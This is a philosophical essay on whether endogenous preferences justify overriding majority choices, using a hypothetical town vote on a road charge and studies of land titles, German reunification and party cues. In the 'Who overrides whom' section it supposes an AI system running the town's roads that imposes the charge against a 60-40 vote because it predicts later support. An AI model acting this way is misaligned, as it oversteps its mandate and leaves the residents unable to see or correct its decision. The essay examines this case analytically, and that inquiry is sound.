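# Whether Preference Endogeneity Licenses Overriding Majority Choices

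## What endogenous preferences are, and what it means to override a majority

A preference is endogenous when it depends on the same laws, markets, information or habits that it is used to judge. Someone who has always parked free outside the shops will probably see free parking as normal and a fee as an imposition. If she had grown up with parking meters, she might never have given the fee a thought. When her council asks her whether parking should be free, her answer will depend partly on the rule she is judging. A preference is exogenous when an analyst treats it as fixed independently of the arrangements being judged.

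Whether a preference is endogenous depends on which rule is in question. The same taste can be endogenous to parking rules and, for practical purposes, exogenous to the voting age. Calling a preference endogenous also does not imply that it is insincere or mistaken. A woman may love swimming because she grew up near a public pool, and still be right to want the pool to stay open.

Some writers have drawn political conclusions from this, chiefly that a democracy may sometimes correct its citizens' preferences instead of simply satisfying them. The best known is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1986) and returned to the subject in *Republicanism and the Preference Problem* (1990). *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a commentary on his work, mentions among his examples addiction,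 preferences formed in miserable social conditions, and the broadcasting of high-quality programmes. None of these, as described, involves a majority that has voted the other way, and whether the reasoning extends to such cases is a separate and harder question.

### Why economists took preferences as given

Economists and many political theorists have usually started from people's existing wants and asked how well institutions serve them. One reason is respect for persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Kantian views hold that denying an adult the right to make her own decisions, however mistaken, treats her as a means to her own good. John Stuart Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life best "because it is his own mode". This complicates judging an intervention by its benefits, because if being able to decide for oneself is part of a good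 life, an intervention that leaves someone healthier and richer may still leave her worse off.

In practice, nobody can observe what a man would have wanted with more time, better facts or a different upbringing, only what he did, such as buying a small car or voting no. There may be no single answer to what he would have wanted if his wants change with how the question is phrased.

The power to override majorities could also be abused. Once officials may act on what people "really" want, an official who is losing an argument can always claim to know what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument for rule consequentialists, who judge a rule by the results of having it. They should reject a rule that permits such interventions if nobody can pick out beforehand the rare ones that do more good than harm.

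One can accept any of these reasons and still believe that preferences have causes. The economist Friedrich Hayek remarked that economists ought to take preferences as given, yet *F.A. Hayek on the political economy of endogenous preferences* (Dold and Lewis, 2022) documents several places in his own work where endogenous preferences play a significant part. So the fact that preferences are endogenous does not by itself refute the convention. Endogeneity arguably makes the measurement problem worse, since an estimate of what people would want under other arrangements has to account for how those arrangements would change their preferences.

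### A town votes on a road charge

In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, the council proposes a charge for driving into the centre. Sixty voters oppose it and 40 support it, but after living with the charge for a year, 58 would support it. In a real town, nobody would know in advance that support would rise to 58.

For support for the road charge to rise from 40 to 58 out of 100 people, at least 18 of the 60 opponents must change their minds, and more if any early supporters turn against it. Forty-two people would still be opposed. The totals don't show why anyone changed their mind. One woman may have expected longer journeys and found them shorter. Her neighbour may have sold his car because of the charge and stopped caring what it costs to drive. She has learned something about road charges, while he may have changed his mind only because his circumstances changed.

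A private choice is one a person makes for themselves, typically as a consumer or contracting party, such as whether to drive into town or take the bus. A majority choice is what most voters or citizens express in a vote, referendum or comparable procedure. A person's private choices can differ from how they vote. A resident may drive into town every morning and still vote for a congestion charge, hoping it will clear the road of other drivers, so the number of cars on the road is poor evidence of how the town would vote.

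To override people is to act against their expressed choice without their consent. If the council brings in the charge despite the vote, it overrides the 60 people who voted against it. If it first persuades 11 of them to switch, the charge has 51 supporters and the council does not override a majority, although 49 people still dislike the result.

Correction differs from overriding in that it replaces an expressed preference with an estimate of what people would want under better conditions. A council that sets aside the 60–40 vote and works from a forecast of 58 in favour is correcting. A planner who publishes that forecast but leaves the decision to the voters has not overridden anyone. A court that strikes down a vote because it violates someone's rights has overridden a majority, but it need not have corrected anything, since it can accept that the voters wanted what they voted for.

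People can dispute whose standard determines what counts as "better conditions". In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe separates judgements that are mistaken by the person's own evaluative standard from those that are mistaken only by a standard outside it. An opponent of the charge who wants short journeys, and wrongly expects the charge to lengthen them, is mistaken by her own standard, whereas an opponent who cares less about clean air than the council thinks he should is mistaken only by the council's, if at all. But Ben-Moshe counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as internal. This makes the internal standard less modest than it sounds, because an official can always claim that a man's ideal self loves clean air, even if the man has never shown any sign of it.

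Legitimacy is the right of a person or institution to make a decision for others, which is distinct from whether the decision is correct. Even if the council is right about the charge and the 60 are wrong, the council may have no right to impose it and the 60 may have every right to refuse it.

### Paternalism, hard and soft, about means and about ends

Paternalism is interference with people's choices for their own good, because they are thought to misjudge it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes that doing so will improve the other's welfare or promote the other's interests, values or good.

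The "only" matters in the town. Suppose the council imposes the charge because exhaust fumes harm children who live on the main road. That overrides 60 voters, but it is not paternalistic towards them, just as a ban on dumping waste in the river would not be. It becomes paternalistic if the council's reason is that the 60 misjudge what is good for them. Real councils have mixed motives, and the encyclopedia raises but does not settle the problem of a legislature that passes a rule for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough. Paternalism can also occur where nobody has expressed a choice, as when a doctor conceals a diagnosis from a patient who never thought to ask.

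*Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines soft paternalism roughly as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not properly voluntary. The standard illustration is Mill's man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross, she must let him. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. A soft paternalist council might therefore postpone the vote on the road charge, send every household the traffic forecasts and then count again. If there were 60 informed votes against the charge, the council would drop it. A hard paternalist council might impose the charge anyway.

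Nudges steer people while leaving every option open; default rules are the usual example. Writers on nudges often use "soft" differently, to describe measures that are easy to avoid. The sense based on voluntariness is more useful for a vote, because a resident who loses the vote cannot opt out of the charge.

The other distinction concerns what the person has got wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "weak" paternalists, who will interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, from "strong" paternalists, who will also interfere with ends they consider mistaken or irrational. A weak paternalist may make a driver wear a seat belt if she really prefers safety to convenience, but only a strong paternalist may make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if he really prefers the wind in his hair to his safety. Clearer names for these positions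 are paternalism about means and paternalism about ends. In the town, the woman who wants short journeys and has the wrong forecast is mistaken about means. A man who accepts the forecast but objects on principle to paying for streets his taxes built is not making that mistake, so overriding him for his own good would mean overriding his ends.

Whether an intervention concerns means or ends depends on how broadly the end is described. If the end is "a good life", every intervention concerns means, but if it is "driving to the market square this Saturday without paying", almost every intervention concerns ends. Anyone who wants to override the 60 has an incentive to choose the broad description, so a claim that a measure affects "only means" needs checking against what the voters said they wanted.

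Behavioural research on how people depart from perfect rationality has reopened the argument. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, sorts the participants into coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans; libertarian paternalists, who favour nudges; and antipaternalists, who would at most strengthen people's ability to choose well. He thinks nudges are often better when choosers differ from one another, and that the welfare case for coercion is stronger when all or most of them err. That reasoning fits private choices better than votes, because diners with different tastes can order different meals, but a town must either have a road charge or not.

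### The inference in five premises

The argument that runs from endogenous preferences to an override of the majority has five premises:

1. People's preferences depend on existing arrangements.
2. So those preferences cannot settle whether the arrangements are good.
3. Some of the preferences are defective.
4. Someone can identify the defect and correct it.
5. That someone is entitled to do so.

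If all five hold, that someone may act against the 60. Each needs its own defence, and the defences are of quite different kinds.

The first premise is a causal claim that researchers can test. Even an excellent study showing that a law changed people's opinions would support only this premise, not the other four. The second premise concerns justification and rests on Sunstein's claim that it is circular to defend a law by the preferences it has produced. Even if he is right, it follows only that the 60 votes do not prove the present arrangement good, not that the arrangement is bad or that the 60 voters are wrong.

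The step from there to the third premise requires a standard that separates defective preferences from sound ones. Without one, the argument implies that every preference with a cause is defective, including the swimmer's.

The fourth premise is about competence. In *Paternalism and Psychology*, the Harvard economist Glaeser asks whether people with a limited capacity for rational decisions would not also be limited in their political decisions. His question gives some reason to distrust the 60 votes, but the same reason applies to the council, whose members have the same kind of minds and were elected by those voters.

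The fifth premise is about legitimacy, which the council would not establish even by knowing for certain that 58 residents would come to support the charge. It might borrow a contractualist defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as justifying interference when all of us would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. But 60 residents refused the charge when asked, and 42 would not agree to it even after the year. A defender of the override has to explain why an agreement people would give under other conditions should outrank a refusal they have already given.

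### Who overrides whom

The last two premises speak of "someone", and a good deal depends on who that is.

A majority can override private choices. If a town votes to make seat belts compulsory, residents who would rather drive without one have to buckle up. Those who voted for the law have consented to it, so it is paternalistic, if at all, only towards the rest. Much familiar state paternalism, such as compulsory pension contributions and motorcycle helmet laws, takes this form wherever most voters back the law. In these cases the majority overrides private choices through its vote, so they offer little direct support for acting against a vote.

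A majority may also bind its later self. Suppose that after the trial year the 58 vote to forbid any repeal of the road charge for ten years. Self-binding means restricting one's own later choices in advance, alone or through law. It is fairly easy to understand for one person, because whoever sets the restriction also has to live with it. It is less clear for a town, because within ten years some of the 58 will have died or moved away, and newcomers will live under a rule they never voted on. Self-binding has limits even for individuals. Mill would not allow people to contract themselves into slavery, arguing that such a contract destroys the freedom that makes contracts worth respecting.

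When a court or an official overrides a majority, the one overriding is plainly distinct from the people overridden. A judge who annuls a vote normally appeals to a constitution or to somebody's rights, and doesn't need to correct the voters' preferences. But a mayor who imposes the charge on the grounds that the town will thank her in a year relies on all five premises of the inference.

Finally, an AI system may override a majority. Suppose the town puts such a system in charge of its roads and instructs it to do what the residents want. The residents have voted 60 to 40 against the charge, but the system predicts from years of traffic records and survey answers that 58 in 100 would support it after a year, so it switches the charge on. Correction and override then happen in a single calculation. The residents would find the charge in force despite their recorded vote against it, and they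 could not know why unless somebody published the prediction.

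## How law, markets and information change what people want

Many people in a town with free parking probably think parking should be free. The rule may have shaped their opinion, or people who already wanted free parking may have voted for it. To show that an arrangement changes what people want, researchers need two groups that were alike until something outside their control put them under different arrangements. Experimenters can create such groups deliberately, and wars, borders and lawsuits have occasionally created them by accident.

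It also matters whether researchers find a change in beliefs, values or tastes. *Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) defines beliefs as positive statements, for example about how the economy works or what other people are like, and values as normative statements about how the economy ought to work. Tastes are likings. In the hypothetical town that voted on a road charge, a traffic count could show that an opponent is wrong to expect longer journeys, but not that she is wrong to enjoy driving or to object to paying for streets her taxes built. An official correcting a false belief is therefore doing something quite different from changing a value, although a survey answer or a vote often reflects both beliefs and values.

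### Owning a thing and valuing it

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. Someone who would pay at most £3 for a mug might demand £6 to sell it once she owns it. Economists call this difference the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. If the effect extends to legal rights, then how much residents value a parking space depends partly on whether the law has already given it to them.

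Economists disagree about how much of the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices comes from ownership and how much from the way experimenters measure it. In a common design, each participant names a price for a mug, and the experimenter then draws another price at random. A seller sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as the price she named, and a buyer buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than the price he named. Under these rules, participants do best by naming exactly what the mug is worth to them. But a participant who mistakes the exercise for haggling will name a high price as a seller and a low one as a buyer, which produces a gap even if ownership has not affected his tastes.

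In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"* (2005), Plott and Zeiler used procedures meant to remove participants' misconceptions about the experiment and found no gap for mugs. In a 2011 reply, they maintained that such procedures can make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, reported failing to replicate the 2005 result. A reassessment with the same title as Plott and Zeiler's 2005 paper confirmed the absence of a gap for mugs but reported a persistent one for lotteries under the same procedures. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* concentrates on participants who clearly understood the price rule and concludes that such misconceptions do not explain the effect.

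The gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up seems to be real for some goods under some conditions, but there is no agreed size to apply to legal rights. The gap could well be larger for a right someone has relied on for twenty years than for a mug she has owned for ten minutes. For valuable rights, though, a gap can arise without any change of taste, because a person's income limits what she can pay for a quiet street but not what she can ask for giving one up.

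### Land titles in Buenos Aires

Land is more like the entitlements that laws create than mugs are. In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, thinking it belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law expropriating the land to give it to the squatters. Eight owners accepted compensation and five went to court, and four of those cases were still pending two decades later. As a result, some families obtained legal title while close neighbours on similar plots did not, for reasons unrelated to either group.

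Di Tella and colleagues surveyed the settlement in 2003, focusing on 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. They asked four questions about what they call pro-market beliefs, and had a polling firm ask residents of Buenos Aires at large the same questions. The table gives the percentage who chose the pro-market answer.

| Answer | Squatters without title | Squatters with title | Buenos Aires residents |
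|---|---|---|---|
| One can succeed on one's own | 32.2 | 43.9 | 44 |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| One can trust other people | 29.5 | 41.3 | 47.6 |

The difference on effort was not statistically significant, and squatters without titles already resembled the rest of the city on that question. On the other three questions, titles added 12 to 18 percentage points. Income, schooling and house size did not explain the effect. In *The Formation of Beliefs*, the published version of the study, Di Tella and colleagues report that titled squatters scored 20 per cent higher than untitled ones on an index of market beliefs.

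Some of the four answers may not be beliefs. A woman who says that money is important for happiness may be describing what she herself enjoys, which is a taste. Even when an answer is clearly a belief, both groups may be right. Someone who can legally sell her house may be right that she can succeed on her own, while her neighbour, who could still lose his in court, may be right that he needs a large group behind him. A council that changed his belief to match hers would then be giving him a false one.

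The study was not designed to identify why titles changed the answers. Owners may have new experiences and learn from them, or they may adopt whatever beliefs suit their new position, for instance because believing in self-reliance helps them keep working. In the second case, the squatters' beliefs changed without their learning anything about how the economy works.

### Markets and regimes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, surveyed a much wider range of evidence on how economic institutions affect the people who live with them. Drawing on experiments, anthropology, psychology and history, he identified effects on tastes, values, psychological dispositions and how people frame a choice. Framing is easy to confuse with taste. A man who would gladly help his neighbour move a sofa may refuse if she offers him two pounds. He still likes helping as much as before, but the offer makes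 the favour seem like badly paid work.

How markets will change what people want is hard to predict. Montesquieu thought that commerce went with gentle manners, whereas Marx and Engels thought it left little between people except self-interest. Researchers also can't learn much by comparing people who own property with people who don't. Di Tella and colleagues point out that people whose beliefs favour free markets also tend to value wealth and work to accumulate it, so the beliefs may have come before the property.

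The division of Germany offers a way to avoid this problem, because ordinary Germans did not choose which side of the border to be on in 1945. East Germans then spent 45 years under a communist regime that kept incomes close together. In 1988, graduates there earned on average 15 per cent more than blue-collar workers, compared with 70 per cent more in the West. Since 1990, both populations have lived under the West German system.

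In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) compared East and West Germans' views on who should be responsible for the financial security of families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people needing care. They used responses from a household panel in 1997 and 2002, with about 11,400 yearly observations of West Germans and 7,000 of East Germans.

In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans, depending on the question, to say that responsibility should lie only or mostly with the state. This holds after adjusting for age, income, education, occupation and household size. The gap was much wider among older people, at 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier, compared with 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

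Self-interest explains part of the gap between East and West Germans' views on the role of the state. Reunified Germany redistributed money to its poorer eastern states, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that these transfers explain about a quarter of the gap. Beliefs about the causes of success seem to explain less. East Germans were 11 points more likely than West Germans to agree that social conditions determine their possibilities in life, but accounting for that belief shrank the gap only slightly. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in values, or in beliefs the survey did not ask about, such as whether private insurers pay claims.

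All this assumes that the two populations were alike before the border divided them. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed on many socio-economic measures before the Second World War. It also shows that about a fifth of the East German population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and that those who left were not a random sample. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, the East would have ended up more favourable to the state without anybody changing their mind.

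Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if migration explained the whole gap, each person's opinion should have stayed the same after reunification. But the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002, and about two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals who changed their answers. This is good evidence that opinions can change under a new regime, but it does not show that the old regime produced the whole original gap. The age pattern is not conclusive either, because the people who fled before 1961 came from the older generations, among whom the gap is widest.

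The gap between East and West Germans' opinions has also been narrowing more slowly. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln projected that, at a steady pace, it would disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification. A gap remained in 2017, and since 2002 most of the convergence had come from younger people replacing older ones. Later institutions have not simply reversed whatever effect the regime had on people's opinions.

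### Following a representative or a party

Opinions can also change without a change in the law. In Broockman and Butler's *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), American state legislators sent their constituents official letters whose content the researchers had assigned at random. Eight legislators took part, according to the Washington University in St. Louis news release *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014).

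*How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, another account of the work, describes two experiments. In one, some constituents answered a survey and then received a letter in which their legislator took the opposite side on an issue, while others received no letter. In the other, some letters explained the legislator's position very briefly and others explained it in detail. The letters moved opinion significantly towards the legislator's position. WashU reports that constituents who disagreed with a letter did not think less of the legislator, however much justification it contained. Butler expects better-known politicians to have larger effects. This is plausible, but voters may also have firmer opinions about a president than about a state legislator they have barely heard of.

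In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) studied a Danish party that suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues. They surveyed a panel of citizens in five waves around the reversals and found that the opinions of the party's supporters changed too. Because the same people answered before and after, a change in who called themselves supporters cannot explain the shift. In a separate study, *Party over Pocketbook?* (2021), they looked at a dispute over the pay and work rights of Danish public employees and found that party cues influenced opinion even where citizens had a personal stake.

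Voters who follow their party may still have opinions of their own, because they can learn about a policy from the party's position on it. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results, reports early findings from a related project that citizens use what they know of a party to infer what a policy contains and what it would do. If a party that has always defended low earners backs a road charge, a supporter may reasonably infer that the charge will not hit low earners hard. She has then changed her belief about the charge while caring about low earners as much as before. She could be wrong about the charge, in which case better information might change her mind again.

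Direct experience and what people hear from politicians can have opposing effects on their beliefs. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization* studies a privatised water company in Argentina. People who had seen the company's investments first-hand rated water privatisation, relative to other privatisations, 0.8 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10 than people who had not gained access to water. Priming respondents with government propaganda against privatisation almost offset this difference. The propaganda seems to have had less effect where the company had invested, so people with evidence of their own may be harder to persuade, whether by a government, a party or, more recently, an AI system.

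### How large the effects are

The German and Argentine effects are large enough to decide a close vote but too small to explain most people's opinions. In the town with the road charge, a shift of 15 points would cut opposition from 60 to 45 per cent and reverse the result. Yet after four decades of communist schooling and state television, only about 20 per cent of East German voters chose the successor to the old ruling party in the 1998 federal election. The party won 1 or 2 per cent in the West, and the regime very probably explains much of that difference.

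Similarly, most squatters with titles still said that success takes a large group and that other people cannot be trusted. The majority answer differed between titled and untitled squatters only on the question about money.

East Germany is also poor evidence about what any one law can do, since its regime controlled schools, the press and the economy all at once. The land titles come closest to a single legal change, but even they made no clear difference to one of the four answers. Polls taken before and after a single measure, such as the abolition of the death penalty or a road charge, are harder to interpret because other things change in the meantime. The evidence supports the view that existing arrangements partly shape preferences, but it gives little reason to think that a single law often produces them outright.

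An average effect also does not identify the people it acted on. Land titles raised the number of squatters who thought money important for happiness by about 18 in every 100, but nobody can tell which people changed their answers, and more than 18 may have done so if some moved the other way. Even if a council somehow learned that years of free driving had added 15 votes to the opposition to its road charge, it would not know which of the 60 opposing votes to discount.

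## Why a law cannot be justified by the preferences it creates

Suppose a councillor wants to keep driving free and points out that 60 of the town's 100 voters agree with her. If some of them agree only because driving has always been free, she is using an effect of the rule to justify it. Similarly, a brewery could claim that its beer is the best in town because people who grew up drinking only that beer prefer it.

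The circularity argument is an objection to defending a law by citing the preferences it creates. A law leads people to like it, and its defenders then cite that approval in its favour. Under a different law, people would have liked that one instead, and its defenders could have made the same case. A defence that works equally well for either law gives no reason to choose between them. Sunstein made this argument in his 1986 article in the University of Chicago Law Review and again in 1990, against the view that a government should take private preferences as it finds them.

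Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, extended the subject to environmental law. An invented example shows how cost-benefit analysis can become circular. A factory's smoke drifts over 100 households, and a filter would cost £450. If the law lets the factory pollute, each household would pay £3 for clean air, or £300 in total, so an analyst advises against the filter. If the law gives the households a right to clean air, each might want £6 to give it up, or £600 in total, so the analyst recommends the filter. Either law passes the test, because the test relies on valuations that the law has affected.

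### The fox and the coerced subject

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made a similar point in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, using the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he does not want them. Elster argues that the fox's indifference cannot justify keeping the grapes out of reach, since he thinks them sour only because he cannot have them. Someone who judges arrangements by how well they satisfy existing wants would miss this and see no loss to the fox. The argument doesn't show that he should get the grapes, because they may really be sour.

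The fox has an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to a lack of options. Most of the 60 have always been able to drive into town and simply like doing it for free, so their preference is not adaptive in this sense. Sunstein's argument covers them too, because it applies to any preference that a legal rule has produced.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams stated a narrower principle. If people accept a justification for a coercive power only because that power made them accept it, their acceptance does not support the justification. A king who jails doubters and has every school teach that God chose him cannot cite his subjects' belief that God chose him. It is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief, since nearly everyone gets their first moral beliefs from an upbringing they could not refuse. Williams suggested asking whether people would give up the belief if they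 understood how they came to hold it. The king's subjects might, but a motorist who learns that free roads made him fond of free roads will probably stay fond of them, and nobody coerced him. Williams's principle therefore gives little reason to discount the 60 votes. Sunstein's does apply to them, but it also applies to almost every other opinion about an existing law.

### Two votes in the same town

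The force of the circularity argument depends on how the town would vote under each regime. The table compares the original town, where support rises from 40 to 58, with three others that have different numbers.

| Pattern | Support for the charge without it | Support for the charge with it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each regime supports itself | 40 | 58 | Whichever is in force |
| The charge wins from both sides | 55 | 70 | The charge |
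| Free driving wins from both sides | 25 | 45 | Free driving |
| Each regime is rejected from within | 58 | 40 | Whichever is not in force |

If support is 55 without the charge and 70 with it, living with the charge wins over at least 15 people. Their preferences are endogenous, but the council does not need to identify them, because the charge has a majority under either regime. If support instead rises from 25 to 45, the charge loses under either regime, and a council that correctly predicts 20 converts still has no majority to appeal to, now or later. In both cases, the dependence of preferences on the charge does not change which option wins. The winning option may still be a bad one, since voters under both regimes might believe the same bad traffic forecast or share a love of cars created by decades of road building.

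In the original town, most residents prefer free driving while driving is free, but most prefer the charge once it is in force. If no early supporter turns against the charge, 40 residents want it under either regime, 42 oppose it under either, and 18 favour whichever policy is in force. The circularity argument applies only to those 18, though they decide both votes.

Leaving out the people who changed their minds may exclude some who had good reasons, like the woman who expected longer journeys and found them shorter. The other 82 people oppose the charge by 42 to 40. That margin stays at two even if some early supporters turn against the charge, because each of them is matched by an additional convert. But the opinions of the 82 may also have been shaped by other laws, such as the taxes that paid for the roads.

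The argument removes one reason for keeping driving free, that most people who live with free driving want it, but it doesn't give the council a reason to introduce the charge. The later support of 58 people would be as much a product of the charge as the current opposition of 60 is of free driving, although approval given afterwards may matter for some other reason. The town has to choose between the two policies on other grounds, such as how exhaust fumes affect children or what the charge costs a night cleaner who has to drive. The council may also still be bound by the 60 votes, even if they aren't evidence about which road policy is better.

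According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, the cases that favour Sunstein's view, such as addiction, seem persuasive only to someone who already holds a view about the preferences involved that goes beyond the circularity argument. Sunstein partly answers this with a conception of democracy in which public deliberation promotes both autonomy and a richer kind of welfare. But one can accept the circularity argument without accepting that conception, and one still needs a criterion for identifying defective preferences.

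In the last pattern, a majority votes against whichever policy is in force. The town brings in the charge, dislikes it, scraps it, misses it and brings it back. Each vote improves things by the standards voters hold at the time, but after two votes the town has the same policy it started with and has spent money on cameras. Albert and Hahnel begin their chapter on endogenous preferences in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* with a daydream about a walk that never goes uphill because the landscape changes with the walker's path. Similarly, the town could keep voting for changes it prefers without ever making overall progress.

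Such reversals can also happen without a change in taste. Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, compares the problem of endogenous preferences to Scitovsky double-switching in cost-benefit analysis. A policy changes who has money and therefore how much people can pay for things. An analyst may therefore judge the charge better than free driving before it is introduced and worse afterwards, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

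### When approval is still evidence

A critic of Sunstein could object that a preference's origin does not settle whether it has any value as evidence. Residents of a town that bans smoking in restaurants may come to like the ban because meals are more pleasant without smoke. The law caused their preference, but it did so by letting them learn something true.

Justifying a rule by the approval it produces is completely circular only if people would have come to approve of the rule however bad it was. Suppose that, after a year, good road charges have majority support nine times in ten, and bad ones six times in ten because people get used to almost anything. Someone who initially thought a charge equally likely to be good or bad should be 60 per cent confident that it is good after learning that most residents approve of it. If bad charges also won approval nine times in ten, she should stay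 at 50 per cent. In most real cases nobody knows these rates. The circularity argument is therefore better understood as a reason to give approval less weight than as proof that approval is worthless.

Democracy may create some of its own support. *Political economy. On the endogeneity of political preferences* (2015) draws on 380,000 individual observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. It compares people in the same country and year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy, and reports that support for democracy increases with that time. They may have learned that elections remove bad governments, or they may have become used to elections. Either way, democrats would be unwise to rest their whole case on democracy's popularity among people who live in democracies. But few would conclude that the case fails, because it also rests on other grounds, such as protection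 against tyranny.

### Economics without fixed preferences

Economists who evaluate policies by how well they satisfy preferences have a larger problem, because the policies also change those preferences. How serious this is depends on why they want to satisfy preferences. Hédoin distinguishes the claim that people know best what is good for them, the claim that satisfying their preferences usually benefits them in practice, and the moral principle that people should be free to decide for themselves. If the town's residents give opposite answers under the two regimes, it is harder to claim that they know best about roads. The moral principle is less vulnerable to this objection, because it does not depend on the residents being right.

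The German economist Viktor Vanberg builds on something close to that principle. He gives weight to what people choose, provided their choices are voluntary and informed, and not to a quantity of satisfaction that an economist computes on their behalf. Experts may tell people what they are likely to want later, but that knowledge gives them no authority to disregard a choice. On this view, the 60 votes count because residents cast them, whatever made those residents fond of free driving. Nobody is using the votes to prove that free driving is good, so the circularity objection fails. But the town can't use Vanberg's approach to decide which of two self-supporting regimes is better. Under his approach, free driving is acceptable while residents choose it, and the charge would be acceptable if they later chose to keep it.

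His requirement that choices be informed may also be less effective than it seems. Halpern and colleagues gave seriously ill patients forms for choosing their future care. When comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 43 per cent when life-prolonging treatment was ticked. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random, and offered everyone the chance to change. Only two of 132 patients did. Perhaps many of them thought the options about equally good, but telling people what has influenced them evidently does not always remove the influence.

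Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co‐evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, puts more weight on how people form their preferences. Because people influence one another all the time, he asks whether those influences compete, not whether preferences are free of influence. Support for free driving would count if the town's motorists, cyclists and shopkeepers had debated it, but not if the council owned the only newspaper.

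This test is better at detecting the influence of propaganda than that of habit. A town has only one set of road rules at a time, so even if debate is lively, residents experience only free driving day to day, unless a neighbouring town has tried something else. A resident can also hear every side without ever examining her own opinion. The economist Amartya Sen has stressed that freedom includes the power to question prevailing norms as well as having options.

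Von Weizsäcker's second argument concerns majorities directly. He calls preferences adaptive when people lean towards whatever they already have. This is a wider use of the word than for the fox, who lacked options. A town with adaptive preferences would not keep changing its mind, because everyone who wanted the charge beforehand would still want it afterwards, and support could not fall from 58 to 40. But stagnation would be likely, because a majority attached to existing arrangements would vote down most changes. Von Weizsäcker's remedy is a market economy, where a firm can offer something new without first winning a vote, alongside public deliberation and piecemeal reform. He treats endogeneity as a reason to leave some matters to the market, which is very different from letting officials reverse a majority's decision. His remedy is of limited use for roads, because a road charge applies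 to everyone at once, whereas a phone company can win customers one at a time.

Another response is to measure something other than preferences, such as reported happiness. But *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions may shape both outcomes and the aspirations people judge them against. A woman who has come to expect clean air may be less content on a slightly hazy day than her grandmother was in smog.

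Many economists instead still judge policies by preferences but launder them, counting only what people would want with full information and careful thought. Hédoin traces this idea to well before behavioural economics, and cites the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted to exclude malicious preferences as well as mistaken ones. Laundering would settle the town's vote if the two regimes differed only in what residents knew, but not if a year of quiet streets had changed what they enjoy. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) argues that there are promising solutions for small interventions such as nudges, but that these do not work for large ones, and proposes a framework that still gives preferences the central role. Scale plausibly matters because someone who gets a new pension form can judge it by her other wants, which the form has not changed, whereas rebuilding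 a country's transport over forty years may change most of what she wants.

Hédoin also considers treating one person as several selves and adding up their preferences. Each resident of the town would have one self without the charge and one with it. If all 200 selves count equally, 98 support the charge and 102 oppose it. If the later selves get double weight, because they will live with the charge for many years, the charge wins by 156 to 144. The result depends on the weights, which the residents' preferences cannot determine.

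Hédoin's main objection is that such sums leave out the person, and therefore autonomy, because momentary selves have preferences but only a person has values. He suggests that paternalism could be compatible with liberal principles if reasonable people who know their own failings voluntarily agreed to a rule for collective decisions that might sometimes go against their preferences. For instance, the residents could agree to try any road scheme for a year before voting on it. The council could then introduce the charge for a year under that agreement, without claiming to know what the 60 opponents really want.

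## Telling defective preferences from preferences that merely have causes

Suppose the residents have not agreed to a trial year, and the council wants to know whether it may discount some of the 60 votes against the charge. The 40 votes in favour also have causes, so the council needs a test that some preferences fail and others pass.

A preference can be tested procedurally, by how someone came to have it, or substantively, by whether the thing she prefers is good for her. The two tests can give opposite results. If a man dislikes cigarettes because his brother tricked him into it, his preference fails the procedural test but passes the substantive one. The results are reversed for a woman who takes up smoking after reading all the medical evidence.

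To compare the tests, suppose a researcher could read the opponents' minds and found one main reason behind each vote:

- 31 simply like driving into town for free.
- 12 wrongly expect the charge to lengthen their journeys.
- 7 live where no bus runs. Five of them would take a bus if there were one, and two have persuaded themselves that buses are horrible.
- 5 saw advertisements from a car-park company that worked on them without their noticing.
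- 4 drive out of habit and wish they didn't.
- 1 objects on principle to paying for streets his taxes built.

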